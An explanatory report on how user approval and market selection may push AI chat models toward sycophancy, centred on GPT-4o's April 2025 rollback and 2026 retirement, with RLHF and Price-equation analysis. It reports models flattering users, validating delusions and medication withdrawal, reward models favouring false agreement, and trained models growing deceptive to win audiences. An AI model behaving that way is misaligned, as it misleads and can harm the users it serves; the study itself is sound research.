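# User demand as a market force favoring sycophantic and engaging AI models

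## How user approval decides which AI models are trained, released and kept

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to write answers. Companies keep changing these models after release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of one model, GPT-4o, in the year after its launch. Before each update, the company chooses among candidate versions. Users influence that choice, mostly without knowing it, by rating answers, returning to the assistant and paying for subscriptions.

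If people reward agreement and praise more than correction, selection by user approval could fill the market with flattering models without any engineer setting out to build one. Researchers disagree on whether it does. OpenAI says an over-agreeable model raises safety concerns in areas including mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behavior.

### Sycophancy, warmth and engagement

Sycophancy means agreeing with, validating or praising a user when the facts or the user's interest call for correction or doubt. The simplest cases involve facts that anyone can look up. *Alignment Without Understanding* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system confirming a user's belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The paper adds that a system can also go along with a user's judgments and feelings.

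Social sycophancy is sycophancy about a person's conduct or self-image, where there is often no checkable right answer. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as excessive protection of the user's "face", the sociologist Erving Goffman's word for the self-image a person tries to maintain around others. In one case, a park visitor found no bins, left bags of trash hanging on a tree branch and asked whether that was wrong. GPT-4o praised the visitor's intention to clean up.

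Warmth is a friendly, caring manner, with or without sycophancy. Engagement is how much and how often people use a product, whatever they gain from it. An invented message helps distinguish them. A woman writes that she quit her job today to open a bakery, and that selling a hundred loaves a day at $4 will make her $12,000 a month in profit. She adds that her husband is hurt because she didn't tell him first, but it is her life. Here are four possible answers.

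| Answer | Warm? | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| "What a brave step! $12,000 a month will change your life, and he'll soon see that you had to follow your heart." | Yes | Yes |
| "Congratulations, this must be a huge day. The $12,000 is what you take in before flour, rent and wages, so expect far less profit. And do talk to him tonight. He carries the risk too." | Yes | No |
| "Correct, $12,000 a month. The decision was yours alone." | No | Yes |
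| "$12,000 is revenue, not profit. You should have told him first." | No | No |

The sum can be checked, and calling it profit is a mistake. Nobody can look up whether she wronged her husband, but it is in her interest to hear some doubt about it, so taking her side without question is social sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) points out that an assistant can support and criticize a user in the same reply, and the second answer does both. Engagement is a separate issue, because any of the four answers might end with a question that keeps her typing for an hour, which could leave her business plan better or worse.

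*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) measures sycophancy and warmth separately. In 500 scenarios, a simulated user presses an assistant over five messages, and a second model scores the conversation once for sycophancy and once for how well the assistant acknowledged what the user had shared. The eight models tested tended to give in under sustained pressure, and their replies turned cold when the researchers told them to put accuracy first. So warmth and honesty are compatible in principle, but a company that selects for warmth with current methods may also get some sycophancy.

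Published figures on sycophancy depend on how each test defines it. Using the ELEPHANT test, Cheng and colleagues found emotional validation in 76% of models' answers to personal questions, against 22% of human answers. Pulipaka and colleagues object that ELEPHANT counts acknowledging feelings as sycophancy, so some of the gap is probably deserved sympathy. Tests can also contradict each other. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini ranked as the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT and the most sycophantic on SycEval, which mainly measures agreement about facts. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) counted five ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none of the studies it reviewed asked people whether the answers struck them as sycophantic.

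### From a thumbs-up to a new model

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good example answers, which at OpenAI come from humans or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, and the training program gives each answer a score, called the reward signal. The program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules of behavior, and whether users like them. The weight given to each signal affects how the trained model behaves.

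People cannot rate every answer by hand, so developers collect preference data, records of which of two or more answers a person chose, and train a second model to predict such choices. This is the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual formula. Each answer gets a reward r, and the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

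1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal rewards, the reward model predicts that people are equally likely to choose either one. If one response leads by one point, the predicted chance that people choose it is about 73%. Truth affects the reward only as far as the people choosing can recognize it and care about it. If they favor agreement, responses that agree with them get higher rewards.

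The people choosing may be hired raters with written guidelines, or they may be ordinary users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) describes how a team at Meta used the heart emoji that people can attach to answers from the company's assistant. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart. The team trained a model on a million answers, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They then used its prediction as a reward signal alongside separate ones for helpfulness and safety.

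They picked hearts partly because hearts correlate with retention, the share of users who come back after a day, a week or a month. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. This correlation may exist because people who were going to stay anyway give more hearts.

The team then ran an A/B test, which gives random groups of users different versions and compares their behavior. A light weight on the heart signal raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness scores by 4%. A heavier weight raised the rate by 28%, from roughly 1,000 to 1,280 hearts per million answers, and lowered helpfulness scores by 16%. A very small number of clicks was therefore influencing the model. The more heavily weighted model also began saying goodbye when there was no reason to, because users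 often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant chat.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and the most visible change was a more cheerful tone. These results are good evidence of selection for warmth but only indirect evidence about sycophancy. Still, the model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes scored justified refusals lower.

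OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two side-by-side answers, and patterns of usage. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI gives less weight to time spent and clicks than to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because a short visit may mean the product worked. Someone who asks one quick question every morning scores high on retention but low on time spent. Retention is slow to measure, and Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals like it are harder to turn into a reward model than emoji reactions.

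All of these measures capture revealed choice, which is what people show they want by picking, using or paying for it. They don't record a person's reflective interest, which is what she would want for herself after informed thought and may or may not be the same. For example, the baker might give the first answer a heart and wish a year later that she had got the second.

### Three selection points

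User approval can act at three selection points, which are stages where some models or answers are kept and others dropped.

Training selects which kinds of answer a model gives, but training on preferences may add little sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) took three open models whose developers had published a copy after every stage of training, and gave each copy three sycophancy tests. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the models already reached at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points in those four. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choice of training examples may matter more than what users prefer. The models were small, with three to eight billion parameters (the adjustable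 numbers inside a model), and the result doesn't show how heavy training on live user ratings would affect a commercial assistant.

User approval can decide whether a company releases a model. At OpenAI it is one of several inputs, because the company runs safety checks, automated tests and trials by expert staff before the A/B test. In April 2025, however, OpenAI shipped a GPT-4o update that test users had liked, despite the doubts of some expert testers, and withdrew it within days as too sycophantic. Meta can predict user approval before any user has seen a candidate model. Across ten versions of its assistant, the average predicted heart score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts that A/B tests later found. Han and colleagues therefore propose using the score to block releases that would lower user satisfaction, together with checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety.

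The market selects which companies and products survive. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* attributes the growth in its users to a self-reinforcing cycle of computing power, research, products and revenue. If that is right, a company that attracts users also gains the means to build its next model, and the way its models behave spreads as it grows. OpenAI expects usefulness to attract subscribers, since people whom ChatGPT helps will want to pay for it, but flattery might attract some too.

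### How fast selection can work

An equation from evolutionary biology fits all three selection points. George Price, a chemist who turned to evolutionary theory, derived it in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains that it splits the change in any average into a selection part and a transmission part. Selection changes how common each individual's line is, and transmission covers differences between parents and their offspring. Without the transmission term, and with flattery as the trait, it reads:

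change in average flattery = Cov(success, flattery) / average success

Flattery here is a number from 0 to 1, such as the share of users' mistakes that a model agrees with instead of correcting. Success is the factor by which a model's use grows in one round. The covariance of the two is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when more flattering models tend to be more successful.

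Take three equally common models. The numbers are invented.

| Model | Flattery | Growth factor | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 1.00 | 33.3% | 32.7% |
| B | 0.5 | 1.02 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| C | 0.8 | 1.04 | 33.3% | 34.0% |

Average flattery is 0.5 and average success is 1.02. The products of success and flattery are 0.200, 0.510 and 0.832, with an average of 0.514. Subtracting 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.510 leaves a covariance of 0.004. Dividing that by 1.02 gives a change of about 0.004, so average flattery rises from 0.500 to about 0.504 after one round. At these growth rates, the average would take 27 rounds to pass 0.6.

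Suppose the same three models are instead candidates inside one company that ships only the top scorer. C has a success of 1, and A and B have 0. Average success is one third, the covariance is 0.1, and the change is 0.3, so average flattery rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in one step. Users may still like C only slightly more than B, but B is now dropped entirely instead of growing two percentage points more slowly. Market selection can therefore be slow while release selection is fast, and a company that ships several updates a year repeats release selection with each one.

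The change in the average depends on the sign and size of the covariance. If A and C swapped growth factors, the average would fall to 0.496. Users may also have a preferred level of agreeableness, beyond which they like a model less. If B grows fastest and A and C grow at the same slower rate, the covariance is zero, the average stays at 0.5, and use concentrates around the middle.

Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to a footballer's remark that the way to win is to score more goals than the other team. The equation is useful because it shows what to measure, namely whether more flattering models do better and by how much. The missing transmission term matters more for software than for animals, because a company can retrain or roll back a model between rounds and change how much it flatters without any user choosing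 anything.

Shapira and colleagues have made this kind of measurement for the training stage. They prove that, in an idealized version of RLHF, the change in a model's agreement with a user's false belief equals the covariance of agreement with e^(βr), divided by the average of e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is how hard the training pushes toward it. This has the same form as the equation above, with e^(βr) in place of success. If a model never agrees with false beliefs, its agreement doesn't vary, so training can't increase it. To find the sign of the covariance in practice, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user voices a wrong answer to a factual question, produced 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When the researchers then kept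 only the best-scoring of several fresh replies, sycophancy rose on those prompts as the number of replies grew, and it fell on the rest.

Even within one reward model, the covariance is positive for some questions and negative for more. It also depends on who chooses. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that the tilt toward the more validating answer was 10.6 percentage points in a dataset from paid crowdworkers, 8.6 in votes by users of the comparison site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in a third dataset, Community Alignment.

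There are three competing views about user demand and flattery in AI models. The first is that user demand selects for flattery. Its supporters can cite *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), in which 54.6% of 500 people who had tried three assistants chose the sycophantic one. The second is that competition keeps flattery in check, and *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found no clear upward trend in sycophancy across 54 models. The third is that users are entitled to the warmth they choose. People disagree about whether users prefer flattery and whether companies gain from that preference; whether it weakens on tasks with checkable results, such as code that runs or fails; whether the right standard is what users choose or what they would want on reflection; and whether a company can hold back if its competitors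 don't, or could let each user select a personality.

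## The GPT-4o case, from the 2025 rollback to the 2026 retirement

OpenAI released GPT-4o on May 13, 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default model for the next 451 days. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes this as the longest run of any default model, excluding the original ChatGPT. OpenAI kept the name through each update, so it covered a series of somewhat different models. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shipped an update in August 2024 because experiments and comments showed that users tended to prefer it, though OpenAI had no good way to measure how the answers differed. OpenAI followed much the same process for the April 2025 update.

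### A new reward signal and the version called HH

For the April update, OpenAI changed how it used memory (what ChatGPT retains from a person's earlier conversations), added fresher data, and included more user feedback through an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

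A main training signal can lose influence even if it works as well as before. Suppose a user shows the model a bad business plan, and training compares an answer that corrects him with one that flatters him. The scores below are invented, and the last two columns combine them with different weights.

| Answer | Main signal | Thumbs signal | 80% main, 20% thumbs | 60% main, 40% thumbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
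| Correcting | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The main signal always scores the correction higher, but once the thumbs signal has more than a third of the weight, the flattering answer gets the higher total and training pushes the model toward it. Several changes that each look harmless can together carry a model past such a point, which fits OpenAI's report that each of its changes had looked beneficial when its engineers tested it alone. OpenAI offered only an "early assessment" that each change may have played a part. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, gives a firmer account. It reports that teams examined the update's ingredients afterward and found that training had given too much weight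 to exchanges that users liked.

From the many candidate versions its engineers had built, OpenAI chose the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety and A/B tested them on some of its users. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH did worse with Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. A team member told the reporters that HH felt off, was too eager to keep a conversation going, and validated users in over-the-top language. Accounts differ on how clearly the team warned the company. Three employees said that Model Behavior opened a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers worried more about the change in tone and style. Both accounts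 could be true, since exaggerated praise is partly a matter of tone. But the difference matters, because releasing a model despite a specific warning is a worse error than releasing it despite vague unease.

None of the release checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's written rules for its models discouraged it and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good numbers against a few colleagues' impressions. They launched HH because the users who had tried it responded well, and a week later OpenAI called that decision wrong.

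### Complaints and rollback

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted on X that the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality. That Friday, another user complained that the model had been "feeling very yes-man like lately", and Altman agreed and promised a fix (The Star, *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why*, 2025). The word "lately" suggests the complaint was partly about earlier versions.

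Over the weekend people posted examples. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the model called it "incredibly powerful" when a user claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet". Asked about a "soggy cereal cafe", the model answered that the idea had potential. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* (2025) describes another screenshot, which appeared to show the model telling someone it was proud of them for coming off medication. Some of these users were baiting the model for fun, so the posts are better evidence of how extreme HH's sycophancy could be than of how common it was.

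By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage, though this may not have been enough. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) cites Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who suggested that a prompt cannot simply turn off sycophancy once training has built it into a model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. HH had been the default for roughly four days.

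OpenAI published two explanations. The first, the short *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days. In it, the company wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time, and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* mentioned thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of training. The fuller explanation of May 2 described them as an additional signal in this update and also discussed the decision to launch.

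The diagnosis of short-term feedback does not fit well with what the employees told the Times. If HH brought people back more often, it did better on a measure that OpenAI tracks because it is supposed to show lasting usefulness. But a few weeks of return visits may be too little time to show that users are tiring of flattery. In that case, the length of the trial was a problem as well as the clicks, and OpenAI could have chosen the same model even if it had rewarded retention over the same period.

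In the May account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, to let invited users test some models early, and to block a launch over a model's behavior even when the A/B results look good. The last promise goes furthest because it lets OpenAI put its judgment of a model's character ahead of measured user demand.

### The version that came back

The rollback restored GG, a version from late March. GG was apparently the March 27 update, which OpenAI had introduced as more intuitive, creative and collaborative. On release, it took second place on the LM Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4o got another update in ChatGPT*).

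GG was sycophantic too. On April 27, Altman conceded that "the last couple of" updates had made GPT-4o "too sycophant-y and annoying", and Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that those updates included GG. OpenAI went back to GG anyway because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. Hundreds of millions of people a day therefore kept using a model that Altman had described as too flattering.

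Selection can only act on the available options, and here OpenAI was choosing between a flattering model and a more flattering one. Going back to a blunter version would also have meant a model somewhat worse at coding. GG had been live for about four weeks without an outcry on the scale of April's. Users may have a preferred level of agreeableness, which HH exceeded and GG did not. Alternatively, HH's answers may have been funnier to share, with mockery spreading faster than mild annoyance. The public record does not show which explanation is right.

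### GPT-5 and the August revolt

Over the following months, there were more and more reports of people whose delusions or suicidal thoughts ChatGPT had apparently fed. OpenAI made its next model, GPT-5, less validating. On a fixed set of test messages, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145 for sycophancy and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These figures come from the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's public report on the model's safety tests, as reported in the blog post *GPT-5s Are Alive*.

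This is the largest measured change in flattery in the case, and it came from how OpenAI trained the model. In Price's equation, it counts as transmission, and it went in the opposite direction from selection in April. User preference still played a smaller role through GPT-5's router, a program that decides which of several models answers a message. OpenAI trains the router partly on which responses people prefer and when they switch models.

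OpenAI launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and had GPT-4o write its own eulogy in the launch demonstration. It removed GPT-4o and several other older models from ChatGPT as each account received GPT-5, partly to spare people a confusing menu of models. In *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, Willison (2025) was surprised that there was no transition period.

Users protested within hours. Some had lost a tool their work depended on, and others something closer to a friend. A Reddit post crediting GPT-4o with helping its author through anxiety and depression drew 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. On August 8, a day after the launch, Altman announced that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back. By August 12 it was in every paying user's menu, but free users did not get it back. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before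 any future removal.

The protest was loud, but it is hard to say how many people supported it. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), Lai collected 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o from 381 accounts, about four posts each, between August 6 and 14. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% expressed dependence on it for work, and 6% expressed both. Well over half fitted none of Lai's ten categories. The proportions also vary with the sample. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared 150 posts in Japanese and English and found attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones.

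Attachment to a model is also different from a taste for flattery. Lai found that the forced loss of choice did much to turn private disappointment into collective protest, and the campaigners made the same argument. People also mourned models with different reputations. Platformer mentions users who missed the persona of o3, an OpenAI model built for reasoning. Five days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people in San Francisco held a mock funeral for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had withdrawn. Some of the August revolt would probably have happened if OpenAI had removed a blunt model just as abruptly.

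### GPT-4o's last months in ChatGPT

Between August and the new year, OpenAI partly gave in to the protesters. In September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of an emotional or sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had selected. Subscribers who had chosen GPT-4o for its sympathy could therefore lose it when they most wanted it. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told all employees that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The same month, viewers swamped a livestream with Altman with questions about GPT-4o. He said that some users loved the model and that it was harming others, and he promised to keep it for paying adults, at least for now.

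Wu cites a November post in which a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o insufficiently aligned and hoped it would die soon. Meanwhile, according to OpenAI, the protesters' feedback helped shape the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust warmth and enthusiasm.

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Many subscribers had taken "plenty of notice" to mean more than two weeks. OpenAI (2026) said that the newer models now had the improvements people had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. People with knowledge of the decision told the Wall Street Journal that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain and wanted to move users to safer alternatives, a reason the announcement left out. The Journal's article is available from To Vima as *Inside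 OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*.

### How many people 0.1% was

OpenAI gave a percentage but not a number of people, and journalists' estimates of that number differ by a factor of eight. In *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Fortune), Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) applied the percentage to an estimated 100 million daily users and got about 100,000 people. In *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (TechCrunch), Silberling (2026) applied it to 800 million weekly users and got 800,000.

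A daily base fits OpenAI's wording better, because the company was counting people who chose the model each day. But 100 million looks low for a service that, by the Times's account, had hundreds of millions of users a day in the spring of 2025. With 300 million daily users, for example, 300,000 people would have chosen the model each day. The Journal gave the figure as "hundreds of thousands", which is probably as precise as the public evidence allows.

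A larger problem is that most users could not choose GPT-4o. The Journal's report in To Vima confirms that it was available only to people paying at least $20 a month, who had to select it from a submenu for each new chat. OpenAI's 0.1% figure nonetheless appears to be a share of all users. If, for illustration, 5% of daily users had such a plan, 0.1% of all daily users would be 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o. Free users had talked to GPT-4o by default until August, but afterward they had no way to show that they preferred it.

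Other circumstances also lowered the count. Someone who used GPT-4o twice a week would not be counted on most days. Because emotional conversations were switched to other models, the people who valued GPT-4o most had less reason to select it. By January, a user who wanted a friendlier tone could get one from GPT-5.2 without opening the submenu, so part of the demand for warmth may have moved to the newer models instead of disappearing.

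Still, on the assumption above, 98% of the people who could have selected GPT-4o with a few extra clicks used something else on a given day. Many of them may never have considered it, because users tend to stay with the default. Willison had noticed the same inertia a year after GPT-4o's release, when many users kept using it although the menu offered stronger models. Even so, by 2026 few users seem to have wanted GPT-4o in particular, as opposed to a warm assistant in general, though those who did felt strongly about it.

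The petition gives a rough idea of that intensity. Sophie Witt had started it on Change.org in April 2025. It had just over 13,000 signatures on February 2, 2026, according to PiunikaWeb (2026), and later about 21,900, according to Briefly's *More than 20,000 sign a petition for OpenAI to resurrect GPT-4o*. The later count equals 22% of the lowest press estimate of daily users and under 3% of the highest. These percentages only compare sizes, because anyone could sign, including free users who had been without the model for six months.

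Some users began building their own substitutes through the API, the service through which outside developers run OpenAI's models, where the retirement has been slower. On February 17, OpenAI removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's but kept older ones available. Business and education customers could use GPT-4o inside custom assistants until April 3, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-4o is due to leave the API on January 14, 2027, according to Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026). Supporters were still campaigning in October 2026, when one proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights so that others could run it at no cost to the company, as reported in 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

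### What each channel of demand rewarded

Users in OpenAI's A/B tests preferred HH, which is the clearest support in this case for the idea that demand selects for flattery. OpenAI did not publish the size of HH's lead, however, and a lead just large enough to decide a release might have little effect on the market.

Within three days, public complaints pushed the other way. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Nolan quotes, compared the episode to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that beat the old Coca-Cola in taste tests and then met a customer revolt. She guessed that a flattering answer wins a side-by-side comparison, but that the same people come to hate flattery when every answer contains it. It is equally possible that HH's fans and critics were different people, with a contented majority who clicked and came back and an irritated minority who posted complaints. The distinction matters a great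 deal for a company's revenue. A longer test would have revealed HH's fading appeal if users tire of flattery, but might have confirmed its lead if they merely differ in taste. HH was not live long enough to tell, and OpenAI's accounts do not report whether usage fell that weekend.

Subscribers had influence out of proportion to their numbers. Their protest brought GPT-4o back in August and helped shape GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. But they were loyal to the versions of GPT-4o that came before and after HH, the version withdrawn in April, and those versions were warm as well as sycophantic. Nobody offered subscribers a GPT-4o that was as warm but corrected them more often, so their loyalty doesn't show which of the two qualities they were paying for. User complaints also did not consistently favor sycophancy, since they led OpenAI to withdraw a flattering model in April and restore one in August.

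All of this happened at one company, and OpenAI never publicly changed just one thing at a time. The April update combined new feedback, memory and data. In August, users got a less warm personality, an automatic router and different abilities on the same day that they lost the ability to choose their model. By the following January, price, an awkward menu and friendlier successors were all reducing the number of people who chose GPT-4o. Much of the information about what happened inside OpenAI comes from anonymous employees and from the company's explanation of its own mistake. A cleaner test would randomly assign users to two models that differed only in the weight given to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then follow both groups for several months. OpenAI did not mention such a comparison in its accounts of April 2025.

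## The view that user demand selects for flattery

OpenAI treated the April 2025 update as a mistake in weighing evidence. On this view, any company guided by user approval will repeat that mistake, usually through smaller changes that attract no mockery.

1. Users reward flattery more than they notice its cost.
2. Companies measure that reward.
3. Companies train and release models so as to raise what they measure.
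4. A company that abstains loses users to rivals that don't.
5. So models drift toward flattery, even if nobody intends it.

People can dislike flattery whenever they notice it and still reward it overall, if they enjoy it more often than they notice it, or notice it too late. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had talked with a sycophantic model rated themselves 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions. But *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who felt manipulated, stopped conversing with ChatGPT and kept it only for practical tasks. Many of them believed the flattery was a deliberate business decision. Such reports come from people who noticed the flattery, so they can't show how many never do.

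The second premise supports the argument only if a company's measurements capture the pleasure of flattery and miss the harm. Ratings fit that description fairly well, but they also capture some dissatisfaction. At Meta, Han and colleagues found that a ten-percentage-point rise in a new user's share of thumbs-down ratings was associated with 7% lower odds of staying. They also note that the team often starts with "vibes" when choosing which signal to optimize, then checks them later.

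The third premise holds only if training pushes toward approval hard enough to separate it from quality, and other goals are too weak to cancel that push. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes how, as training optimizes a score harder, the score usually keeps rising while real quality levels off and then falls. Its term for this, "structural guarantee", is too strong for flattery, because the reward models Shapira and colleagues tested favored agreement with false beliefs on only a minority of prompts. At Meta, however, predicted hearts and safety scores were negatively correlated, so training for hearts tended to work against safety unless a separate signal protected it.

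The premise that rivals would win users from a less flattering company has the least direct evidence. It requires that users can switch easily, that flattery sways those ready to switch, and that a more honest company has no other advantage large enough to keep them. If the premise is false, each company's models may still become more flattering because it follows its own users' ratings, but a company that wants to stop this can do so.

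Even if user demand pushes models toward flattery, that does not establish how much harm follows. Conlon and Schwardmann found that their chatbot was sycophantic but still made behavior less polarized for the average participant and task. Models could therefore drift toward flattery and do less damage than critics expect.

### Warnings from 2021 and 2023

The idea that user demand selects for flattery is older than ChatGPT. In September 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in a guest post on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, asked readers to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child has no résumés or references and can judge the candidates only by how they behave. Saints care about the child's long-term interests, Sycophants do whatever makes the child happy now, and Schemers want the company for themselves. Any of them might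 get the job, because an eight-year-old can't tell a good strategy from one that only sounds good.

Cotra argued that people who train a powerful model by rating its behavior are in the child's position. They may get a model that will "single-mindedly pursue human approval", even when the raters are wrong. For example, a model trained to give financial advice based on customers' satisfaction with their returns might put their money into Ponzi schemes. If the raters found out and marked such advice down, the model might become honest, or it might get better at hiding its deception. Cotra also gave the optimists' reply that rewarding honest answers when people can check them may well produce a model that stays honest when they can't.

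Cotra wrote about models far more capable than a chatbot, which would have approval as their goal. The argument from demand requires only that models tend to agree with users. However, the raters in her scenario were trainers, and they faced no competitor who could take their customers.

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) extended the argument to competition between companies. He borrowed three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI models meet all three. Hendrycks wrote that a product can spread by being useful or by only appearing useful, and that training on human judgments could reward a "yes man" that tells users what they want to hear. Companies then copy whatever sells, as TikTok's rivals copied its addictive short clips. This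 doesn't require bad intentions, just as the lancet liver fluke needs no malice to drive an infected ant to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's work, describes a "survival of the most addictive".

Lewontin's conditions establish that selection will occur but, like the Price equation, don't determine its direction. Hendrycks argued for a direction mostly with examples and analogies, and he acknowledged that accuracy also helps products spread. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey for economists, agree that market forces will drive the design of AI agents but leave open which kinds competition will favor.

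### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested the mechanism on a small scale. They had two small open models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles. A model wrote competing versions of each message. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini from written personal backgrounds, commented on the versions and picked a favorite. El and Zou then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the comments. They instructed the models throughout to stay truthful.

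Each trained model then competed against its untrained version on new products, candidates and articles, and GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation or disinformation. The table shows the results for the variant that used the comments.

| Task and model | Wins against untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
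| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the listing didn't mention silicone. Another gave a bombing's death toll as 80 instead of 78. Populist rhetoric also became more common in the campaign statements, and the social media posts encouraged harmful behavior more often. But disinformation fell by more than a quarter in Llama's social media posts.

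El and Zou's headline figures are more dramatic: 6.3% more sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, 4.9% more votes with 22.3% more disinformation, and 7.5% more engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The increases in deception are relative to low starting points. For example, the 188.6% is the rise from 1.7% to 4.8% in the table. The sales and election figures each pair results from different training runs. The run that gained 6.3% in sales raised misrepresentation by 5.7%, and the run that gained 4.9% in votes raised disinformation by 26.2%.

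Deception can't explain most of the success, at least in sales. Llama's win rate rose by almost six percentage points, while misleading pitches rose by about a third of a point. Unless GPT-4o missed many misleading pitches, buyers were mainly responding to something else, such as livelier writing, and the falsehoods were a by-product. A company could perhaps remove them and keep most of the gain, which would make the bargain less necessary than the paper's title implies.

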